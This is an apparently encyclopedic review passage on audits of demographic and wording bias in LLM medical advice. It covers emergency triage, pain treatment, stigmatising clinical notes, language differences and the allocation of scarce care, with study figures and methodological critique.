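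Taken together, the nine models rated Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients urgent only 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more often than the control. In mental health assessment, the increase reached 32 points for some groups.

One case described a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box. Most of the models did not recommend a mental health assessment in the control version but did if the patient was gay, bisexual or transgender. Two physicians who reviewed such cases found no clinical reason for the assessment. In another case, a 70-year-old with high blood pressure had severe chest pain that spread to the back. This can mean a torn aorta, and a psychiatric referral could distract from the emergency.

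The models also changed their answer on the back pain when the patient was heterosexual. A model may treat any unexpected detail as relevant, so part of the gap between a labelled patient and an unlabelled control comes from mentioning sexual orientation at all. This can't explain the whole effect, because LGBTQIA+ patients also received the recommendation about 32% more often than heterosexual ones. When Omar and colleagues questioned GPT-4o about 40 of its recommendations, it cited the patient's group as a reason for 30 of them, usually on the grounds that such patients are more vulnerable to mental illness, and it withdrew 20 of those 30.

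The nine models in the earlier version, GPT-4o and eight open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 families, were all released in 2024 and are now old. The researchers also ran each prompt only once and counted any result with a *p*-value below 0.05 as significant. With 23 identities, four questions and nine models, there are 828 possible comparisons, and about 41 would pass that test by chance if identity had no effect. The small differences in urgency are therefore doubtful in this version, but the largest differences in mental health assessment are much too large to be due to chance.

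Researchers have since applied the same method to other specialties. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) used simulated clinic cases, and *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) used 100 invented emergency cases. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested Chinese models on 19 cases and ran each prompt 25 times, which makes it possible to separate the effect of identity from random variation.

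### Sex and emergency triage

Random variation matters most in studies that count flips. In their EQUITRIAGE audit, Young and Matthews used 9,346 pairs of emergency cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. The table gives the flip rates for three versions of the prompt. For the ordinary prompt, the last column shows how many times a model rated the woman as less urgent for each time it rated the man as less urgent.

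| Model | Ordinary prompt | Name, age and gender removed | Told to ignore demographics | Flips against women per flip against men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 38.1% | 1.11 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 11.3% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 34.3% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 48.9% | 0.92 |

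Young and Matthews had decided in advance to attribute a flip rate of up to 5% to chance, and all five models exceeded it. But they measured the noise floor directly only for Gemini, which changed its rating in 2 of 499 repeated cases. The third column gives a rough idea of the floor for the others. Once the researchers had removed the name, age and gender and made the pronouns neutral, the two versions of a case should have been word for word the same, so any remaining flips must come from the model's own inconsistency. By this measure, DeepSeek and Mistral changed their ratings about as often when nothing changed as when the patient's gender did. (The comparison is imperfect, since a model may be less consistent when it doesn't know the patient's age.)

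The direction of the flips can reveal bias that their total number barely shows. Suppose an audit runs 1,000 pairs of cases through a model with the 8.7% noise floor that Bellibatlu and colleagues found. Without any bias, about 87 pairs would flip, roughly half of them against women, and a split at least as uneven as 52 to 35 would occur about one time in twelve. If the audit instead found 100 flips, 70 against women and 30 against men, the total would be barely above the noise floor, but chance would produce such an uneven split less than once in 10,000 audits.

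DeepSeek's result is an example. Its flip rate of 12.0% and ratio of 2.15 mean that it rated the woman as less urgent in 8.2% of pairs and the man in 3.8%. The difference is about 44 cases in 1,000, compared with 17 in 1,000 for Gemini. Young and Matthews describe their result as much larger than that of an earlier French study of over 150,000 emergency admissions, in which identical patients received a less urgent rating about 2.1% more often when the text described them as female. However, the two studies' results are quite close if we subtract the flips in one direction from those in the other.

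The size of the bias varied with the model and with the patient's symptoms, age and race. Among patients with chest pain, DeepSeek made 91 flips against women and 10 against men, and Gemini's ratio was almost 5 to 1. Gemini also treated women over 65 worse than men of the same age, with a ratio of 2.13, but showed no such bias among patients under 45. In studies of human care, by contrast, the gap between women and men in deaths after a heart attack is widest among young patients, so it is not safe to assume that a model simply copies doctors' prejudices. DeepSeek's ratio also varied by race, from 1.92 for Black patients to 2.79 for Hispanic patients.

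Besides these errors, the models make larger ones that affect everybody. The five models matched the hospital's triage rating in only 35% to 44% of cases. Gemini gave the most urgent rating to 1.6% of patients, while the hospital had given it to 16.8%.

### Prompts meant to reduce bias

The simplest remedy is to tell a model to be fair. Young and Matthews added an instruction to judge only clinical severity and not let demographics influence the decision. For Gemini, the ratio of flips against women fell from 1.34 to 1.10, with no loss of accuracy. For DeepSeek, which had the strongest bias, the ratio barely changed, from 2.15 to 2.12. The flip rates of Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano at least roughly tripled, and GPT-4.1-Nano began to rate men as less urgent more often than women. Young and Matthews suggest that the instruction may draw a model's attention to the details it is supposed to ignore.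 The instruction may also make the model less consistent, and repeating the same prompt would have shown whether it does.

Asking the models to reason step by step did more harm. Agreement with the hospital's ratings fell for all five models, and the flip rate rose for four, with DeepSeek's rising from 12.0% to 57.5%. Gemini's flip rate didn't rise, but only because it gave 93% of patients the most urgent rating, regardless of their identity. The models seem to have treated each risk factor they listed as a further reason for urgency. However, the test used only one step-by-step prompt, and none of the five models was trained to reason before answering.

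Removing the patient's identity necessarily brought DeepSeek's ratio to 1.00, because it made the two versions of each case identical. Real women and men might still be treated differently, since their records may differ in other ways related to sex, such as the medicines they take or the words a nurse chose. The change also made the models' ratings less accurate, because age matters in triage. Agreement with the hospital's ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect, dropped slightly for Gemini (from 0.60 to 0.58), more for DeepSeek (from 0.54 to 0.45) and by about half for Nemotron (from 0.44 to 0.21).

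### Homelessness, insurance and psychiatric history

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* covers many details besides race and sex that can influence a model. The researchers gave ten open models 352 real cases from a children's emergency department and added one phrase at a time about the child's background. They first ran every model five times on the same cases, and excluded one because it gave the same answer all five times in fewer than 4% of cases. Seven of the other nine were perfectly consistent.

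Even when a model answers consistently, a change in its rating is not always a sign of bias. Qwen2.5-7B changed its rating in 15.9% of cases when the researchers added the word "White" to the description, and in 19.0% when they added "Non-Hispanic Black". Almost any added phrase might change the rating in a borderline case, so the effect of race is better measured by the difference between the two rates, about 3 percentage points or 11 children out of 352, than by the 19.0% alone.

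Social circumstances had clearer effects, despite the instruction to consider only clinical severity. Adding a phrase about stable housing led Qwen2.5-7B to rate 18% of children as less urgent and almost none as more urgent, while a phrase about homelessness led it to rate 16% as more urgent. Needing an interpreter also raised urgency more often than speaking English did (17% against 5%). But a history of substance use lowered urgency in 20% of cases, compared with 11% when the text said there was no such history.

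Large models and models built for medicine could still be unstable. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the largest, and MedGemma-27B-IT, which Google built for medicine, each changed their ratings after 41% of all added phrases. The most stable model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had trained further on triage cases, changed its rating after 5% of the phrases, compared with 16% for the original. It still raised the urgency of every case when the researchers added that the child was having a seizure, so it had not simply learned to ignore additions. But nurses had rated most of its training cases, so it could be consistent and still share the nurses' biases.

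Some of these details may legitimately affect urgency, so it is hard to say what the right answer would be. A psychiatric history, for instance, can matter when a patient arrives confused. Jarrett and colleagues (2026) addressed this by linking their audit of emergency triage to what happened to the patients. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) summarises the results: psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, frequent visits and age led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. Homelessness had harmful effects in this audit, although in the children's cases it mostly raised urgency.

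An effect may also appear only for certain combinations of characteristics. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied sex and race together in emergency triage. They found that LLMs handled missing information better than conventional statistical models did, but favoured some combinations of sex and race in particular clinical situations.

### Null results on pain treatment

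Doctors in the United States treat the pain of minority patients less than that of White patients, so it makes sense to look for bias about pain in models trained on medical text. In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models for this bias, some with several settings, for a total of 24 configurations. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The researchers wrote six cases with the help of an LLM and took 50 more from Q-Pain, a set created by a clinician. They gave each patient one of four races and one of two sexes, and compared the models' answers for each identity with those for a White man in the same case. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. In the Q-Pain cases, they also chose a dose.

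None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. For pain ratings, this is strong evidence that any bias is small. The largest difference in the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points, and doctors generally regard a change of about two points as clinically important. Six comparisons were significant under a less strict correction applied to each model's results separately, and all six favoured Black patients, if a higher pain rating or more opioids counts as favourable. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned before answering, it offered an opioid to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

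The evidence on opioids is weaker. With only six cases, the first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. In the Q-Pain cases, the researchers could show that the difference in offering an opioid was smaller than 10 points in 229 of 238 comparisons, but smaller than 5 points in only 170. A 5-point gap would mean that one patient in 20 went without a strong painkiller because of race or sex. Nine of the 17 configurations that answered the Q-Pain cases offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly have offered one to another patient more often. Since the clinician's answer was a low dose in all 50 cases, the test cannot show whether models wrongly refuse opioids to some groups when the right decision is a close call.

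The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. When the patient was a White man, Gemma 3 chose the high dose in 6% of its answers and Llama 3.2 in 93% for the same cases. Even two copies of Gemma 3 differed by about 25 percentage points. One ran on the researchers' own computer with its numbers stored less precisely, and the other ran on a commercial service. A hospital's bias test of one copy therefore doesn't cover the other. Differences between models could also create inequality that a counterfactual audit would not detect. If hospitals with mostly Black patients bought one model and hospitals with mostly White patients bought another, the two groups could receive very different doses even if neither model's answers depended on race.

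Young and Matthews also measured how often decisions change by chance. When they repeated a prompt with the same identity, Gemma 3's decision on strong opioids changed in 17.9% of pairs of answers to their own six cases. When they also changed the stated race or sex, it changed in 19.3%. They then used the same seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, for both patients, and only 5.7% of decisions differed. Fixing the seed can remove much of the random variation and make a small bias easier to find, but it made no difference for about half the configurations where they could set it, including all those that reasoned at length.

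A test can also find no difference between patients because it gives the model nothing to decide. In a pilot, the researchers included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models repeated it every time. The researchers removed the rating before the main study, but Llama 3.2 still gave each of the six cases one fixed score, whoever the patient was. Its equal scores are therefore weak evidence of how it would treat patients if it made finer distinctions. All the models also had to give short answers in a fixed format, so the study would have missed any bias that appears only in longer explanations.

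### Names, labels and other cues

A researcher who wants to test for racial bias must decide how to indicate the patient's race. The text can state it outright, but a model that has learned to be careful with such words may behave differently when it is given only a name. Using names is also a problem because they suggest age, class and region as well as race.

Young and Matthews used two names for each group in their six cases, which probably kept them from reporting a false finding. Gemma 3 appeared to rate other groups' pain slightly higher than White men's. The other groups scored 0.13 points higher on average than one White man, Greg Baker, but only 0.01 higher than the other, Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the study, the results would have suggested that the model rated White men's pain lower than anyone else's. The differences are tiny and Young and Matthews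 did not test them formally, so the name itself may not be the cause. Still, with only one name per group, nobody can distinguish the effect of the group from the effect of the name.

EQUITRIAGE shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a name from that of other cues. When Young and Matthews changed only the word for the patient's gender, DeepSeek still rated women as less urgent 1.57 times as often as men. When they replaced a name with another from the same race and gender, the ratings showed no clear direction. The word for gender therefore seems to affect DeepSeek's ratings more than the name does. For Gemini, changing either cue alone changed the rating more often (about 19%) than changing both together (11.7%). Young and Matthews suggest that a matching name and gender may reinforce each other and make the model's ratings more stable. A simpler explanation is that they ran the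 single changes through a different online service from the original cases, which could by itself have changed some answers.

Larger studies outside pain care have found the same dependence on cues. Young and Matthews report that Tonneau and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to compare different ways of signalling the same group. The cues changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways, so the apparent bias varied in size and even in direction. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage in which only the applicant's or patient's name differed. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. Asking the model to rank people against each other instead of rating them one at a time affected the results about as much as changing the names did.

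A hospital record may state a patient's race, while someone who writes to a chatbot may reveal it only through a name or a way of speaking, and a model could treat the two differently. In the pain study, the models rated Black patients' pain slightly higher than White patients' in 15 of 17 configurations when the text stated race and in 12 of 17 when it gave only a name. An audit therefore needs to test the cues that will appear when the system is used, with several examples of each.

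### Why the audits disagree

The audits disagree less about race than their headlines suggest. In the earlier version of their study, Omar and colleagues found that models rated Black patients urgent more often than the control, but by less than two percentage points. The pain study could not have reliably detected a difference that small in opioid decisions. The few differences that stood out in the pain study went in a similar direction, towards more treatment for Black patients. The large effects in these audits mostly concern other characteristics, such as sexual orientation, housing and, in some models, sex.

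Weak methods explain some of the more alarming numbers. A study that doesn't measure how often a model changes its answer when the same prompt is repeated will count random changes as bias. A study that compares patients whose identity is stated with patients whose identity isn't will also count the effect of adding any phrase to the prompt. Both problems make a model look more biased than it is. Neither explains the 91-to-10 split in DeepSeek's changed answers for patients with chest pain, or the gap in mental health assessment between gay and heterosexual patients, since the prompts stated the sexual orientation of both groups. The newer studies have weaknesses too, and a small number of cases makes it easy to miss a real bias.

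Newer models may also be less biased, at least on race. The best evidence comes from Q-Pain, whose cases researchers have tested on both old and new models. GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) recommended different treatment depending on race and gender, but Young and Matthews found no such pattern in newer models in 2026. GPT-4 and an earlier Gemini model also showed no bias on 40 real pain cases, and a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health detected no effect of race or gender on its advice about urgency. Since GPT-3, developers have trained models to follow instructions and avoid prejudice, which could explain the change. But Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, which are much newer than the models Omar and colleagues tested in 2024, both rated women's cases as less urgent than men's. None of these audits covers the most capable models now available, so they cannot show whether the improvement has continued.

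The task probably matters more than the age of the model. GPT-OSS-120B was tested in both the triage audit and the pain study. In the children's triage cases, adding a phrase about race or language changed its rating 53% of the time, compared with 26% in simpler vignettes written in the style of a triage handbook. In the pain study, its ratings were almost the same for all groups, except that it rated Black women's pain 0.16 points higher at one setting. Part of the difference between the two studies comes from what they compared, because the triage audit compared each case with one that had no added phrase, while the pain study compared each patient with a White man. But the model and the comparison were the same in both sets of triage cases, so the choice of comparison cannot explain the difference between them. The right answer is fairly obvious in handbook vignettes. Real notes leave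 more room for doubt, and an irrelevant detail is more likely to change a close decision.

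## Medical tests that change how the patient's case is told

AI systems fairly often give potentially dangerous medical advice, apart from any differences between groups of patients. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested 24 systems on 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, so the questions came from people who know which details matter. Specialists and other doctors rated how much harm would follow from taking or omitting each of 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

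More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a necessary test that the system never mentioned. Some of these are debatable, because the grading software often counted an action as missing if an answer only implied it. Still, patients are less likely than doctors to notice an omission.

Wu and colleagues also wrote ten altered versions of each case, changing details, such as an item of medical history, that specialists agreed should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the altered versions. This sensitivity is a problem for all patients, but it becomes a source of bias when the irrelevant details are more common in one group than another.

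Suppose a model misses 5% of emergencies in tidy messages and 10% in messages full of typing errors. If 10% of one group's messages are full of errors and 40% of another's are, the model misses 5.5% of emergencies in the first group and 7% in the second. The gap of 1.5 percentage points is the effect of the errors (5 points) multiplied by the difference in how often the groups make them (30 points). An audit that changed only the patient's stated race would find no bias. Researchers have measured the effects of many kinds of wording, but they know much less about how often different groups use each kind, so they can seldom use their results to estimate a gap between real groups.

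### A relative who plays the symptoms down

In January 2026, days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues in New York tested its advice on how urgently patients need care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), this was the first independent safety evaluation of the product. The team wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one with added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, barriers to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether a relative or friend played the symptoms down. For each of the 960 answers, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks,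 see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies, each time advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours. In an asthma case, it identified an early sign that the patient was breathing less well, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. When the team later tested it on textbook emergencies (a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta), all 128 answers were correct.

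The relative's remark had a significant effect only in borderline cases, for which the physicians on the team accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The share of answers that differed from the baseline rose from 3.3% without the remark to 13.3% with it. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), where 1 would mean no effect. The practical harm was smaller than the odds ratio suggests. Only 21 of the 40 changed answers moved towards less urgent care, and only 3 of the 480 answers to borderline cases fell below the lowest level that the physicians considered safe.

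Race, gender and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect. For race, however, the odds ratio was 1.96 with a confidence interval of 0.51 to 7.53, so the odds of under-triage for Black patients could have been from about half to more than seven times those of the comparison group. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that this result does not demonstrate equity.

Test results made a clearer difference. ChatGPT Health chose the right level in 77.9% of answers when the vignette included objective findings and in 54.6% when it did not. Most of the improvement came from vignettes about minor problems, where it correctly advised staying at home 95.3% of the time with findings and 34.4% without. Someone who owns a blood pressure monitor or can look up recent laboratory results may therefore get better advice than someone with the same illness who has neither, although the study did not compare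 real users.

Normal test results could also distract from a danger. In one scenario about suicidal thoughts, a banner with a crisis line's number appeared in all 16 answers when the vignette gave no laboratory results and in none of the 16 when it gave normal ones. The team tested more scenarios of this kind and found no consistent pattern. The banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes, and not reliably for the most serious ones.

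### The same emergencies in other formats

The 51.6% figure comes from only four vignettes, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Of the 64 answers to these vignettes, 33 were not urgent enough, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma. One of the journal's reviewers objected that 960 answers do not amount to 960 tests if most of the variations hardly affect the result.

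The prompt was also unlike a normal conversation. The model had to answer with a letter from A to D, rely only on the message, and ask no clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much this mattered. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so they gave one version of each of the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using four formats with the same medical facts. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also sorted the free-text answers, including their own, into the four triage levels.

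| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage in the four emergency vignettes | Accuracy in all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original | Free text | 35% | 80.6% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% | 84.4% |

The free-text "misses" were less serious than they appear from the numbers. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis but no laboratory results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, seeing a doctor that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not test. The scale has no level for such a plan, so the judges often recorded it as a visit within 24 to 48 hours. When the models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they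 chose the emergency department every time. For the asthma patient without test results, however, most answers fell short of the emergency level in every format. A physician who reviewed some of these answers thought the lower level was appropriate for that patient.

ChatGPT Health also looks less unusual in a fair comparison. On the single version of each vignette that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used, it had under-triaged one of the four emergencies, and its accuracy across all 60 vignettes was 80.0%, close to the six models' 81.8%. Four emergencies are far too few to tell whether it is worse than the other models.

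The reply has weaknesses too. An earlier version argued that natural conversation restores the models' performance, but Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say their evidence does not support that claim in general. In their first experiment, which used a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers and in none of the 25 single-letter answers, the opposite of the pattern in the table. Because each format produces a new answer, the study cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

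The free-text answers may create a different kind of inequality, because about 60% of them made emergency care depend on something the patient would have to check or report. Such advice is safest for people who have a glucose meter or a thermometer, understand the instructions and reply. Free-text answers were also more accurate when the vignette included objective data (84.7%) than when it gave only symptoms (72.6%), so the advantage of having test results is not limited to ChatGPT Health.

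The relative's remark may not affect every system. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a reference tool for clinicians. The tool under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, and the remark made no detectable difference (odds ratio 1.08, confidence interval 0.62 to 1.88). Its main fault was excessive caution, since it sent people to a doctor in 68% of the cases where they could have stayed at home.

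Other chatbots also tend to be too cautious when they have all the facts. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the chatbots rated 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies as less urgent than they were, and that 97% of all their errors overstated the urgency. But few people in a crisis would write as much or as clearly as the test messages did. Each message contained everything needed for the right answer, and half were longer than 564 words.

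Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health as it was in January 2026, so their figures are a poor guide to the version that OpenAI began opening to all US adults six months later. Mount Sinai announced that the team would also evaluate updated versions.

### Spelling, tone and health literacy

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) studied how AI models respond when patients describe the same problem differently. They used invented messages from cancer patients and real posts from a Reddit medical forum, excluding cases where gender mattered medically. They reworded the messages in nine ways and asked four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, whether the patient should manage at home, see a doctor, or have a test or referral. The table gives the results for the question about managing at home.

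| Change to the message | Advice changed | Increase in reduced care (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| More colourful language | 12.9% | 6.5 |
| More uncertain language | 9.8% | 3.0 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8% | 5.2 |
| Gender removed | 7.4% | 3.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0% | 1.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8% | 3.5 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4% | 3.6 |

The last column is the better guide to harm because it shows the direction of the changes. By this measure, colourful language had the largest effect, and typing errors had no statistically significant effect.

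Gourabathina and colleagues chose the changes to represent groups of patients. For example, typing errors and extra spaces stand for people with limited English or little experience of computers. But no such people wrote the messages, and someone with limited English may also choose different words or leave out symptoms. The link between tone and gender has more support, because earlier research associates uncertain and colourful language with women. If that holds for messages to chatbots, a model that responds to tone could disadvantage women even when their messages don't mention their gender. LLMs also associate African American English with stereotypes, and researchers have examined this effect in criminal sentencing.

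When the researchers added extra spaces to every patient's messages, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. The men and women had written about different problems, which could explain part of this gap. The models are now old, and a small LLM made the changes to gender and tone. Its colourful versions of the Reddit posts were about a tenth longer than the originals, so it may have added content as well as tone.

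*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compared the models with doctors. Ten physicians made 7,356 judgments on original and reworded cases, and none saw two versions of the same case. On the original wording, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians (91.7% against 90.5%), although the physicians' majority vote defined the right answer. When the cases were reworded in colourful language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16.

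A rewording could change what a case means medically, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same. Averaged over all the changes to tone and gender, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen and 14.2 for a version of DeepSeek-R1, but by only 1.3 for MedGemma. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points. Selecting cases this way favors the physicians in the comparison, but it doesn't explain the drop in the models' accuracy, which shows that the models reacted to wording that did not change the physicians' majority decision.

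In the earlier study, from 2025, the reworded messages mostly led to less care. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. An expressive patient might therefore stay at home with a serious illness after asking one model, or pay for a needless visit after asking another. *Sense and Sensitivity* also used older models, and it does not show that either error affects a particular group of real patients more than others.

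Newer models may still give less complete answers to people who know fewer medical terms. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started with 60 low-risk questions about topics such as the age limits for a vaccine. They phrased each question in English and Chinese, formally and informally, and with and without precise medical vocabulary. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered all the questions, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

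But every model left out more when the question suggested low health literacy. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher means that more is missing, the scores for formal English questions rose by 0.08 to 0.15. This effect is small, especially compared with the 0.79 difference between the best and worst models. A user who writes in plain language would gain more from switching to a better model than from learning medical vocabulary. The missing material included warning signs and next steps, which matter more to someone who doesn't already know them. Because all the questions were low-risk, the study cannot show whether the same happens in an emergency.

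### Stigmatising words in medical notes

Patients don't control what clinicians write in their notes, and the wording may affect how an LLM responds. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wrote notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. They then replaced neutral phrases with ones that expressed doubt, blame or contempt, but left the vital signs and test results unchanged. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" in the neutral note "is insisting" that the pain is 10/10 in the altered one.

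Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, chose from four treatment plans for each patient. The researchers scored the least intensive plan 0, the two intermediate plans 50 each and the most comprehensive plan 100. All nine models shifted towards less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single phrase caused a statistically significant shift, and more phrases caused a larger one. Expressions of doubt had the largest effect. The shift was greatest for fibromyalgia patients, possibly because no laboratory test can confirm their illness and the models have little to rely on except the patients' own accounts.

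The wording had a far larger effect than the patient's name, age, gender or race. This fits the small racial differences that recent counterfactual audits have found, but it also shows how racial bias could persist even if changing a patient's stated race made no difference. Huang and colleagues cite research on electronic records that found racial bias in how clinicians judge patients' credibility. If doctors express doubt about Black patients more often, a model that ignores race but responds to doubt will recommend less treatment for Black patients, even if race is deleted from the record.

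Stigmatising words are common enough for this to matter. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted consultation notes with the versions that clinicians approved. At least one stigmatising term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the approved versions, so on balance the clinicians' edits made the problem slightly worse. However, the study searched for terms on a list, and some of the matches may be harmless in context.

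The experiment by Huang and colleagues probably overstates the effect of tone alone, because some of the paired phrases also differ in their facts. For example, the patient "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" in one version but "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" in the other, and a careful doctor might treat these two patients differently. The scoring also counts more care as better, which isn't always right for strong painkillers. Each model answered 1,920 prompts for each illness, but these were all variants of one story.

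Huang and colleagues tried two remedies on the most affected model for each illness. Letting the model reason at length before it answered reduced the effect but did not remove it. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well, which suggests that models can respond to stigmatising phrases without recognising that they are stigmatising.

### Differences between languages

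Language defines an affected group more clearly than tone does, because everyone who can write only in Somali depends on how well a chatbot handles Somali. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models in 15 languages with questions based on professionally translated health information. It grouped the languages by how much training text is available. English, Spanish and Hindi were among those with the most, Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali were in the middle, and Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali had the least.

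One test measured how often a model expressed uncertainty instead of giving a wrong answer. All the models scored lowest in the four languages with the least text, but some dropped much more than others. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 90.7% in the middle group of languages to 84.0% in the lowest, while Phi-4-mini, a much smaller model, fell from 90.7% to 24.5%. Small models are attractive where people speak those four languages because they can run cheaply on a phone, so relying on a test in English or Russian could be dangerous.

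Not every measure followed this order. One test measured how often a model avoided gender stereotypes by counting how often it filled a gap in a sentence with a gender-neutral word. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 56.5% of cases in the languages with the most text, 83.7% in the middle group and 52.8% in the group with the least. Bengali pronouns don't mark gender, so the scores partly reflect grammar.

The differences are smaller and less predictable between two languages that both have plenty of text. In MIRA, Chinese questions did not consistently receive less complete answers than English ones, and DeepSeek and Qwen, both developed in China, did no better in Chinese. Neither MIRA nor CLINIC tested how the models triage the same patient in different languages. A chatbot that is overconfident in Hausa might miss more emergencies in that language, or it might send more people to hospital than necessary,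 as many models do in English.

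## Tests in which a model must choose who gets scarce care

A chatbot that is unsure about a patient's chest pain can recommend going to hospital. The trip may be unnecessary, but it usually does little harm to other patients. If three people need the only free intensive care bed, there is no such cautious answer, because giving the bed to one patient means refusing it to the other two. A model that favours one group in these choices therefore disadvantages another.

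### Rules for sharing out too little care

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) lists the main principles ethicists have proposed for these cases: maximising benefit, treating people equally and giving priority to the worst off. Maximising benefit can mean saving the most lives or the most years of life, and equal treatment can mean a lottery. The principles often lead to different choices, as they do for these three invented patients.

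| Patient | Survival without the bed | Survival with the bed | Years left if the patient survives | Expected years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, 70 | 10% | 80% | 10 | 7 |
| Ben, 30 | 40% | 80% | 50 | 20 |
| Carla, 50 | 2% | 22% | 30 | 6 |

To save the most lives, the hospital should choose Anna, because the bed raises her chance of survival by 70 percentage points. To save the most years, it should choose Ben. To help the worst off, it should choose Carla, who will almost certainly die without the bed. (Someone who thinks the worst off are those who have lived the fewest years would choose Ben again.) A lottery gives each patient a one-in-three chance of getting the bed, but it saves 0.43 lives on average, compared with 0.70 if Anna gets it.

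Counting years of life disadvantages older patients by design, and it also disadvantages any group that dies younger, even when poverty is the reason. A model can therefore apply a defensible rule consistently and still give most of the beds to one group. But none of these rules gives weight to race or nationality when patients' needs and prospects are the same.

### Which rules models follow

Models seem to favour equal shares when asked about principles. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), 11 models had to choose between competing values and favoured justice over every other, at rates from 57% for Qwen3-14B to 70% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. They mostly treated justice as equal distribution, and less often as distribution according to need. An equal share may be far too little for a small group of very ill patients.

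*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on cases that earlier researchers had given to people. In each case, two patients need a kidney but only one is available. The patients differ in age, drinking and the number of relatives who depend on them.

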